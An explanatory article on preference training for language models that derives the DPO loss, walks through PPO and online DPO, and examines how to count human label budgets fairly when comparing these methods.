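# Comparing DPO, PPO and online DPO when the number of human preference labels is fixed

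## Preference labels and three ways to train on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers usually apply it after training the model to predict text from a very large corpus and then fine-tuning it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). By that point the model can already summarise a post or answer a question, and preference training changes which of its possible responses it tends to give.

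A preference label records a prompt, two responses to it, and which response was chosen. Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a forum post about a dispute with a landlord. One summary mentions the unpaid deposit, the other leaves it out, and the annotator picks the first. The label doesn't record how much better the first summary was, or why. A gold label is one that comes from a person, or from a simulator that an experiment treats as the truth in a person's place. Human labels often cost much more than generating further responses (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*), so it makes sense to ask what a method achieves with a fixed number of gold labels, called its label budget.

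The approach took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. A neural network learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to score well on those predictions. Other researchers then applied the method to language models, where proximal policy optimisation (PPO) became the usual algorithm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which removes both the separate reward network and the reinforcement learning. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the DPO loss to pairs of responses that the model had just generated, a variant called online DPO.

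### From choices to rewards

PPO and DPO, as RLHF uses them, share a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, its reward. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

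where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. If response A has a reward of 1.5 and response B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and annotators choose A about 73% of the time. The other 27% count as noise in the labels. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. As in chess, only the gap matters: rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%.

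The model implies that annotators almost never make mistakes when one response is far better than the other, but real annotators sometimes click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, and they fit it by minimising

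$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters, $y_w$ for the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the one that lost. This is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier. With the rewards above, a label in favour of A adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss, and a label in favour of B adds about 1.31. Minimising the total pulls the rewards towards values under which the observed choices are likely.

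Once fitted, the reward model can score any response, including ones no person has read. Marking the higher-scoring of two responses as the better one produces a silver label, which may be wrong but requires no further human judgement.

### From the training objective to the DPO loss

The next task is to turn rewards into a better language model. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The SFT model from which training starts serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective is

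$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it equals zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

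This objective has an exact solution, and DPO follows from it. For a given prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into a minimisation, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ brings everything under one logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

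The denominator resembles a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Its sum over all possible responses is the partition function,

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and dividing by that sum gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

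This example uses responses A and B again, as the only two possible responses. The reference policy gives A, the better one, a probability of 20% and B 80%. With $\beta = 1$, the partition function is about 2.22, and the best policy gives A 40% and B 60%. A remains less likely because the penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of A rises above 99.9%.

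For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction cancels it:

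$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[h^*(y_w) - h^*(y_l)\big],$$

where $h^*(y)$ is the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$.

The two-response example confirms this. With $\beta = 1$ the log-ratio for A is 0.70 and for B it is −0.30, a difference of 1, which is the original gap in reward. What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. That policy's implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, is $\beta$ times its own log-ratio, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and the DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of $r_\phi$:

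$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

DPO fits the implicit reward to the labels just as the earlier loss fits a separate reward model, but the same fit also trains the policy. The labels determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so they provide a ranking only for summaries of the same post.

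At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted probability for every pair is 50%. Each gradient step then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly and almost none to pairs that it orders correctly by a wide margin.

The original form of DPO is offline. It trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs collected beforehand, and the policy generates no text during training. Rafailov and colleagues sample the responses in those pairs from the reference policy, but in practice developers often reuse public datasets of responses from other models. If the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference policy, which brings the reference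 policy closer to the data.

### One training step of PPO

PPO optimizes the same objective by trial and error. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for general reinforcement learning and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, developers usually fit a reward model once and leave it unchanged (a static reward model) while PPO trains the policy against it.

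A PPO step starts with a batch of prompts, which need no labels. The policy generates a response to each, and the reward model gives each finished response a single score. PPO assigns that score to the last token and applies a KL penalty to every token (a word or a piece of one). If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference policy gave it 0.1, the penalty is $\beta \log 3$, or about 0.055 at $\beta = 0.05$, the default in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

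A score given only at the end of a response doesn't show which of its several hundred tokens were responsible. PPO therefore uses a second network, the value model, to predict the total remaining reward from the prompt and the response so far. A token's advantage is the total reward from that token on minus this prediction, so it is positive when the rest of the response turned out better than predicted.

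The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, within limits. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response, and let $A_t$ be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

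where "clip" holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the probability passes 0.12. Clipping removes only the incentive to overshoot. If the probability of that token had instead fallen to 0.05, the full correction would still apply. The value model gets an update too, towards the rewards that actually followed, and the next step starts with fresh responses.

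A PPO step thus compares the policy with two older versions of itself, and readers of the literature can easily confuse them. The KL penalty uses the reference policy, which never changes. The clipped ratio uses the policy that produced the current batch, which changes with every batch. (Ivison and colleagues print the reference policy in both formulas; the original definition is the one above.)

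PPO takes more memory and compute than DPO. It requires a reward model and a value model in addition to the policy and the reference policy, and generating responses took more than 95% of PPO training time in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. But PPO needs no more human labels once the reward model is trained.

### Online DPO and its two meanings

Online DPO applies DPO's loss to responses sampled during training, as in PPO. At each step, the policy generates two responses to a prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and a gradient step on the DPO loss for that pair updates the policy. The next pair comes from the updated policy, so the training data stay on-policy (sampled from the current policy). Guo and colleagues treat the two responses as fixed data when computing the gradient, although the policy generated them. This keeps the update as simple as in offline DPO, with no value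 model.

Guo and colleagues define online learning to include feedback from people, reward models and prompted language models. In their experiment, they prompted a large language model to choose between responses, because they considered human feedback at every step prohibitively expensive. Their figures support this, since a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 labelled pairs.

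As a result, papers use "online DPO" for two different procedures. In the first, people label a set of pairs before training, and a static reward model trained on those labels then supplies silver labels for the policy's new responses. This takes the same number of human labels as PPO or offline DPO, however many silver labels are used in training. In the second, the gold source labels the new responses, so every new pair uses up part of the label budget. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as separate baselines. In its algorithm, replacing the reward model with the gold source turns the first procedure into the second.

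A claim that online DPO beats offline DPO could refer to training with a static reward model or with gold labels. With a static reward model, the policy trains on new text but no new human judgements. The reward model must also assess responses unlike those it learned from, so, as Guo and colleagues note, the mismatch between training data and current policy moves from the policy to the reward model. With gold labels, people judge the current policy's responses.

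| Method | Responses used to train the policy | Source of the judgement | When people give their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | A fixed set of pairs | Gold labels | Before training |
| PPO with a static reward model | The current policy's own | Reward model's scores | Before training |
| Online DPO with a static reward model | The current policy's own | Reward model's silver labels | Before training |
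| Online DPO with gold labels | The current policy's own | Gold labels | During training, often after an initial batch |

DPO is derived from the same objective as PPO, and that objective has one solution for a given reward, so the choice between them should hardly matter if the labels determine the reward. But Singhal and colleagues observe that labels on early outputs may not cover what the policy writes later, for instance once its responses have grown longer. More than one optimal policy then fits the labels, and different algorithms can arrive at different ones. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which method gives the best policy from the same number of human labels, and any difference between the methods then has to be interpreted.

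## What counts toward the label budget

To compare methods at an equal number of human labels, researchers need a rule for counting them. Singhal and colleagues define the budget $P$ as the labels collected before training plus those collected in every later round:

$$P = |D_0| + |D_1| + \dots + |D_T|,$$

where $D_0$ is the initial labelled set and $D_t$ the set from round $t$. Only the first term remains for methods that collect all their labels before training.

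This sum covers the labels that train a model. Developers also need judgements to set the learning rate and to choose between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ecologists who train species classifiers face the same problem, since one expert's time has to cover both training and checking. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies and called a study "budget-complete" only if it accounts for validation labels as well as training labels. Almost none did. Applied to preference labels, their test gives

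$$B = n_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t + n_{\text{selection}},$$

where $n_{\text{selection}}$ is the number of gold labels spent on tuning, early stopping and choosing checkpoints. Labels that only measure the finished policies stay outside the budget, provided nobody uses the result to go back and adjust an arm.

Only gold labels count toward the budget, and the same judge can be gold in one experiment and silver in another. In one of Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the gold labels come from GPT-4, and 500 of them cost $60. In another, they come from Eurus, an existing reward model, so its judgements count toward the budget. If people provided the gold labels and Eurus only helped with training, its judgements would be silver and would not count.

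### The accounts of one experiment

D2PO, the method that Singhal and colleagues propose, trains a reward model on new gold labels while the policy is learning, and uses that refreshed reward model to produce silver labels. They tested it on four synthetic tasks, in which a program computes the reward, and on one realistic task:

- In Word Collector, the policy answers a prompt in 50 words and earns a point for each of 30 common words that it includes.
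- In Unique Nouns, it earns a point for every different noun in 50 tokens.
- In Contrastive Distillation, the reward is high for text that a model with 1.3 billion parameters finds likely and one with 125 million finds unlikely.
- In Math Expressions, the policy works out an arithmetic expression step by step and loses points for every character edit that separates its steps from the correct ones.
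- In UltraFeedback, a public collection of chat prompts, GPT-4 or Eurus judges the answers.

The policies are small by current standards. Singhal and colleagues used OPT-125M for the first three tasks, OPT-1.3B for arithmetic and Llama-2-7B for chat.

| Arm | Gold labels before training | Gold labels during training | Silver labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2,600 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with a static reward model | 2,600 | 0 | 64,000 (used as scores) |
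| Online DPO with a static reward model | 2,600 | 0 | 64,000 |
| Online DPO with gold labels | 1,600 | 1,000 | 0 |
| D2PO | 1,600 | 1,000 | 16,000 |

Each arm uses 2,600 gold labels, while the number of silver labels ranges from zero to almost 25 times that. The other synthetic tasks follow the same pattern with more online labels. Word Collector uses 4,000, for a total of 5,600, and the remaining two tasks use 2,000 each, for a total of 3,600 per task.

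The 1,600 initial labels are used for a warm start. In the D2PO arm, they train both the first reward model and, through DPO, the first version of the policy. Because both models use the same labels, those labels count only once toward the budget, whereas separate sets would have required 3,200.

The label totals include the warm start, but the plots of reward against labels count only the labels collected after it. In one comparison, D2PO needed 100 online labels to reach a reward for which online DPO with gold labels needed 300. Including the 1,600 warm-start labels brings the totals to 1,700 and 1,900, so D2PO needed only about a tenth fewer labels overall. The totals matter to a developer who has to collect every label, but one who already has the initial labels only needs to compare the online counts.

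Demonstrations, the example responses used for SFT, also take human work. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) treats SFT and preference annotation as a single budget with different unit costs. A comparison between DPO and PPO can leave demonstrations out of the budget only if all arms start from the same SFT model. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that spending less than 10% of the annotation budget on SFT was enough to significantly improve later preference training on tasks such as mathematics.

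### Tuning, early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

Singhal and colleagues tried eight configurations of online DPO with gold labels on Word Collector, varying mainly how many times the policy trained on each batch. A program supplied 4,000 online labels for each configuration. With human annotators, the eight runs would have taken 32,000 labels to tune a method whose stated online budget is 4,000.

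Tuning can use more labels in online arms than in offline ones. A developer can train offline DPO with eight learning rates on the same labelled pairs and compare the results on a held-out portion of them. An online arm that uses gold labels generates different responses under each setting, and those responses need new labels. Leaving tuning out of the count therefore tends to favour such online arms.

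Preference labels held out for validation also count toward the budget. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023) recommends splitting the starting budget into a training set and a validation set. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2018) increases the validation set used for early stopping in proportion to the training set, on the grounds that nobody with 500 training examples would have another 10,000 for that purpose alone. A developer who starts with 1,600 preference labels and holds out a tenth of them has 1,440 left for training.

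Training labels from later rounds may be a poor substitute for validation labels. D2PO usually collects gold labels on the pairs that are hardest for its reward model to separate. As McEwen and colleagues point out, error rates measured on such difficult cases are higher than on ordinary ones, so developers need a separate random sample for validation.

Choosing the best policy without counting the trials can even reverse a ranking of algorithms. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) reanalysed published results for a simulated hopping robot. They calculated the average score of the best policy from each algorithm if a developer could try only a limited number of its policies. With three trials, simple imitation of the recorded behaviour scored 2,179, and a more elaborate algorithm called CQL scored 2,072. With 30 trials, CQL reached 2,832.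 Imitation had only three settings to try, so a table of best results would have shown CQL far ahead without showing that it needed more trials to get there.

The main plot in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) shows win rate against the number of choices observed, with a large reward model simulating the human annotators. The offline baseline fits a static reward model to as many as 200,000 choices and then trains a policy against it. Asghari and colleagues save every 160th version of this policy and keep the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts, as judged by the simulator. The plotted label count doesn't include those judgements.

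Judging the saved versions adds about 10% to the number of labels at any budget, or roughly 20,000 judgements at the largest one. Each batch contains 64 prompts, so the offline arm saves one version for every 10,240 training labels, and judging that version takes 1,000 more. Real annotators would probably need to make more judgements, because a person makes a single choice for each pair while the simulator outputs a probability (0.7, say), and an average of probabilities is less noisy.

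This omission favours the offline arm, which gets the best of about twenty policies without the search counting toward its label budget. Asghari and colleagues conclude that their online algorithm needs less than a tenth of the offline arm's labels, so counting checkpoint selection would slightly strengthen their conclusion. Counting tuning could have the opposite effect by adding more to the online arms' totals, because each new trial of an online algorithm needs new labels. They developed all four of their algorithms by trial and error and used the same 1,000 prompts to select hyperparameters, but they don't report how many trials each algorithm received.

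Singhal and colleagues gave their baseline a similar advantage in one chat evaluation. They picked the online DPO checkpoint with the highest reward but chose the D2PO checkpoint by its own reward model's score, which uses no gold labels. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, also selected their SFT models by reward-model score. A reward model can keep giving higher scores to a policy that people like less and less, so selecting by its score may pick a checkpoint from too late in training.

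### Repeated labels and rankings

The natural unit for the budget is one annotator's judgement of one pair. Labelling teams often ask several people about the same pair, and according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), it is standard to combine their answers by majority vote. With three annotators per pair, 2,600 judgements yield 866 labelled pairs. If two arms each train on 2,600 pairs, but one has one vote per pair and the other has three, the second has used three times the budget.

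To speed up collection, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, then trained the reward model on every pair that the ranking implied. A ranking of $K$ responses implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Their 33,000 training prompts could therefore have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

Counting every pair in a ranking as a label overstates the human work, because once an annotator has placed A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows without another judgement. Counting the whole ranking as one label understates the work, since putting nine responses in order takes much longer than choosing between two. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) offers a reasonable compromise by simulating annotators who rank responses with a sorting algorithm and measuring their effort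 by the number of pairwise comparisons. Even with the most efficient algorithm, sorting nine responses can take 19 comparisons, while the finished ranking implies 36 pairs. Sorting four can take 5 comparisons and implies 6 pairs, so the choice of counting rule matters mainly for long rankings.

Even single comparisons differ in how much annotator time they take. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that annotators took about 2.5 minutes to read a book passage and another 1.5 minutes for each comparison of its summaries. Three comparisons on one passage therefore take about 7 minutes, while three on separate passages take about 12. If one arm concentrates its labels on a few prompts and another spreads them widely, the same number of labels takes different amounts of time, so studies should report annotator hours alongside the label count.

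### Reward models from outside

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that new projects often use AI feedback or an off-the-shelf reward model instead of collecting human preferences, because human data is expensive and hard to organise. This undermines a comparison at equal labels, because an off-the-shelf reward model already depends on the human labels in its training data.

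A reward model can depend on a very large number of human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a family of open reward models, put just under 500,000 preference pairs through full human verification and curated tens of millions more automatically. Suppose offline DPO trains on 2,600 human labels, and online DPO trains on the same 2,600 plus labels generated by a Skywork model. Online DPO then draws on nearly 200 times as many human-verified pairs. If it wins, the extra human judgements may be the reason, rather than the method.

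Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, distinguish two kinds of published comparison by the data used to train the online arm's preference model. In some, that model was trained on a large outside dataset, and they consider an advantage over offline DPO unsurprising. In others, both arms have only the same fixed dataset, and any advantage needs an explanation. In their own experiment, which is of the second kind, they train the preference model on the offline arm's data and start it from the same SFT checkpoint.

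A reward model trained on outside labels is acceptable if every method in the comparison can use it. Offline DPO, for example, could use one to discard doubtful labels. Otherwise, the label budget should include those outside labels, at least as a separate line.

### What a fixed label budget leaves free

Even when the number of gold labels is fixed, many other quantities can differ between methods. Whether to match them depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who wants the best policy from 5,000 labels should let each method use whatever else it needs, but a researcher who wants to know why one method wins has to hold more of these quantities constant.

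| Quantity | When to match it as well |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled prompts | When one arm might win by practising on a wider range of requests |
| Generated responses | When the comparison concerns where responses come from, rather than how many there are |
| Silver labels | When two arms use the same reward model and differ only in the loss |
| Gradient steps | When one arm might win through longer training |
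| Compute | When computing time is also limited, or costs about as much as the labels |
| Number and delay of labelling rounds | When annotators can't respond as quickly as one of the arms requires |

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) strictly matches its online DPO runs. They use the same prompt pool, starting policy, method of generating responses and optimisation budget, and differ only in the judge and the rule for selecting pairs. Such matching is harder with PPO because it can train on prompts that no annotator has seen. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 such prompts for PPO, almost as many as the 33,000 in their reward-model dataset.

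Matching the number of policy updates can also distort a comparison. In the D2PO experiments, online DPO with gold labels makes far fewer updates than D2PO because it has no silver labels to train on. Singhal and colleagues tried to reduce this difference by repeating each batch. On Word Collector, four repetitions gave a reward of 16.2, eight gave 12.3, and sixteen, which would have equalised the updates, gave 2.1. Matching the updates exactly would have meant comparing D2PO with a much weaker baseline, so they kept four repetitions and reported the remaining difference.

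The argument for not limiting compute is that human labels are expensive relative to it. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a human preference label costs $0.67, based on Google Cloud's rate of $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. At that price, the 2,600 labels for Unique Nouns would cost about $1,740 from people, while a D2PO run with OPT-125M takes around 2.5 hours on at most three GPUs. *Balancing the Budget* puts a preference label from GPT-4o at $0.0011 in February 2025, roughly 1/600 of the human price. If a method can replace scarce human judgements with cheap computation, forbidding that computation would remove the advantage the comparison is meant to measure.

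Industry-wide figures also suggest, though less directly, that human data is expensive. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of computing for the final training runs of leading models. They infer labelling spending from the revenues of labelling companies, which sell many things besides preference labels, and their computing figure excludes experiments and hardware purchases. The ratio doesn't show whether labels or computing would cost more in any particular preference-training project.

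The argument weakens as labels get cheaper or policies get larger. The Skywork team paid between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair, and at the lower price 2,600 labels cost only $260. Training time can also differ considerably between methods. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiment, offline DPO took 0.92 hours and three rounds of online DPO with a static preference model took 2.67 hours. Reporting compute for each arm is easy and lets readers who pay different prices reach their own conclusions.

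Simulated annotators answer at once, so it is easy to overlook how many labelling rounds a method needs. On Word Collector, D2PO requests two gold labels at a time, so its 4,000 online labels arrive in 2,000 rounds. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) in 14 weekly batches. At one round a week, 2,000 rounds would take about 38 years. D2PO's chat experiment is closer to practice, with five rounds of 100 labels. The number of rounds can also affect the result. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) compared batches of 125 to 1,000 labels and found that smaller batches produced better reward models. An online method that performs well with 2,000 rounds might therefore do worse with 14, so a developer who can manage only 14 needs to test it under that limit.

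As Llama 2 improved from round to round, annotators more often judged the two responses nearly equal in quality and found it harder to pick the better one. They also became faster with practice. A label from the fourteenth week may therefore take more or less time than one from the first, but both count as one label in the budget.

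## Which factor each comparison isolates

Seven factors might explain a gap between two methods with the same label budget:

- which policy wrote the responses that people label
- when people label them
- whether there is a separate reward model
- whether the policy also trains on new responses that nobody has labelled
- which loss updates the policy
- whether new labels refresh the reward model
- how the developer chooses pairs for labelling

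The table sets six arms against these factors. Every arm picks its pairs at random, so the last factor has no column.

| Arm | Who wrote the labelled responses | When people label | Reward model | New unlabelled responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Reference policy | Before training | None | No | DPO |
| Online DPO with a static reward model | Reference policy | Before training | Static | Yes | DPO |
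| PPO with a static reward model | Reference policy | Before training | Static | Yes | PPO |
| Online DPO with gold labels | Current policy, after an initial batch | Mostly during training | None | No | DPO |
| DPO with a refreshed reward model | Current policy, after an initial batch | Mostly during training | Refreshed | Yes | DPO |
| PPO with a refreshed reward model | Current policy, after an initial batch | Mostly during training | Refreshed | Yes | PPO |

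Some comparisons have to change two factors at once, because some combinations of factors are impossible. Silver labels require a reward model, and refreshing that model requires labels that arrive during training. PPO also has no obvious offline version because it is designed for samples from the current policy, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

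The table assumes that the reference policy wrote the offline pairs, which isn't true of many public datasets. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that preference training tended to improve large models on standard tests and to make small ones worse. But the human feedback came from work with models of 52 billion parameters, so the labelled responses resembled what the large models would write, and the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of training on another model's responses.

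### The comparisons one by one

PPO differs from offline DPO in three ways. It adds a reward model, trains on new responses and uses a different loss, so if PPO performs better, any of these could be the reason. Online DPO with a static reward model keeps offline DPO's loss but adds the reward model and the new responses, so it differs from PPO only in the loss.

The "loss" factor still combines several differences. PPO uses the size of the reward model's score, while DPO uses only the order of two scores. PPO also needs a value model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that PPO optimises the reward directly, but from noisy estimates based on single samples. DPO reduces the noise by fitting the relation between two samples, but it doesn't guarantee how much a lower loss raises the expected reward. A fair test of the loss gives both methods the same reward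 model, the same prompts and the same number of generated responses.

Offline DPO and online DPO with gold labels use the same loss and no reward model. In offline DPO, people label the reference policy's responses before training, while in online DPO they label the responses of successive versions of the policy during training. The timing alone has little effect, because labelling the reference policy's responses in batches during training would amount to offline DPO with its data in a particular order. Later labels help only because they can depend on what the policy has already learned.

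*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) makes this comparison for protein structure prediction models, with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 oracle calls. It attributes online DPO's advantage mainly to sampling from the current policy. However, the batch size and the number of samples per epoch also affected results at the larger budgets, and the paper has no controlled experiment that separates their effects.

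Comparing a static reward model with a refreshed one, under the same loss, isolates the effect of the refresh. At a fixed label budget, refreshing has a drawback as well as a benefit, because the developer has to hold some labels back and the first reward model in the refreshed arm learns from fewer labels than the static one. Later versions should learn from every label collected so far, as in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which adds a batch of new pairs in each round and keeps the earlier data. D2PO changes a little more than the refresh, since its policy also takes a DPO step on the new gold pairs.

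DPO with a refreshed reward model and online DPO with gold labels both use labels collected on the current policy's responses. The first method trains a reward model on these labels, while the second trains the policy on them directly. Comparing them shows whether the labels improve the policy more when they are used to train a reward model.

PPO with a static reward model against online DPO with gold labels makes a natural headline, the established method against a newer one. It isolates nothing, because the two arms differ in every column of the table. The result can help a developer who must pick one of the two, but it doesn't explain why that one is better. Two further arms divide the comparison into three steps:

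1. From PPO to online DPO, both with a static reward model, only the loss changes.
2. From a static to a refreshed reward model, both with DPO, the refresh is the only change.
3. From the refreshed reward model to gold labels alone, the reward model and its silver labels disappear.

The three gaps add up to the overall gap, so measuring each one can also show effects that cancel out. For example, PPO and online DPO might tie because a large gain from the new labels offsets an equally large loss from giving up the reward model.

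### Differences that the table leaves out

The relative size of the reward model and the policy can change which method wins, even if every entry in the table stays the same. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case of unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the best possible policy, then DPO and the two-stage method (fitting a reward model, then training the policy against it) do equally well. If only the reward model is expressive enough, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, and if only the policy model is, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method.

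The simplest precaution is to build the reward model from the same checkpoint as the policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) did this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They added only one layer to output the reward and trained both models on the same preference data.

The reference policy can also differ between arms. Swamy and colleagues regularise each policy towards the policy that generated its training data. When they start online DPO from a policy trained with offline DPO, that policy also becomes the reference, so the new policy can end up further from the SFT model at the same $\beta$. Keeping the SFT model as the reference in every arm avoids this.

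Asghari and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to change one factor at a time. Its four arms are arranged as a series of steps, and all use a reward model and similar rules for updating the policy.

The comparison between their offline and periodic arms mainly isolates the effect of which policy wrote the labelled responses, although the periodic arm also uses more compute because it trains repeatedly. The periodic arm collects labels in rounds of 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 labels per round. After each round, the reward model and the policy start again from their original parameters and train on all the labels so far. The newly trained policy then writes the responses for the next round.

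The next comparison, with the online arm, involves many more changes. Both models update after every batch without being reset. The policy generates sixteen responses to each prompt and trains partly on the ones that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It also trains on an extra batch of unlabelled prompts at each training step, and every training signal includes a small positive constant, called an affirmative nudge, that prevents a later collapse in performance. Asghari and colleagues tested the nudge separately, but the rest of the gain over the previous arm could come from the more frequent updates or the other changes.

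Their last arm chooses pairs for labelling according to the reward model's uncertainty. This requires replacing the single linear layer at the end of the network with a more elaborate structure, and that change could have helped by itself. They therefore also tried a multilayer version in the other arms and found no improvement.

### Two controls

Two extra runs separate factors that change together in the table. Neither needs new gold labels for training.

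The first control runs offline DPO on response pairs sampled from the reference policy and labeled by a static reward model. It is intermediate between offline DPO and online DPO with a static reward model. Like the online arm, it uses a reward model and many silver labels, but its responses are not resampled as the policy changes. It should use the same prompts, number of silver pairs and number of updates as the online arm.

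Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) included a version of this control in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They combined three loss functions with three sources of training pairs:

- the original human-labelled pairs
- pairs that the SFT policy wrote and a reward model labelled
- pairs from an estimate of the best policy, labelled by the same reward model

They obtained the last kind without training a policy, by sampling from the SFT policy and accepting each response with a probability of about $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. At their usual $\beta = 0.5$, a response whose reward is 0.5 below the highest is accepted about 37% of the time.

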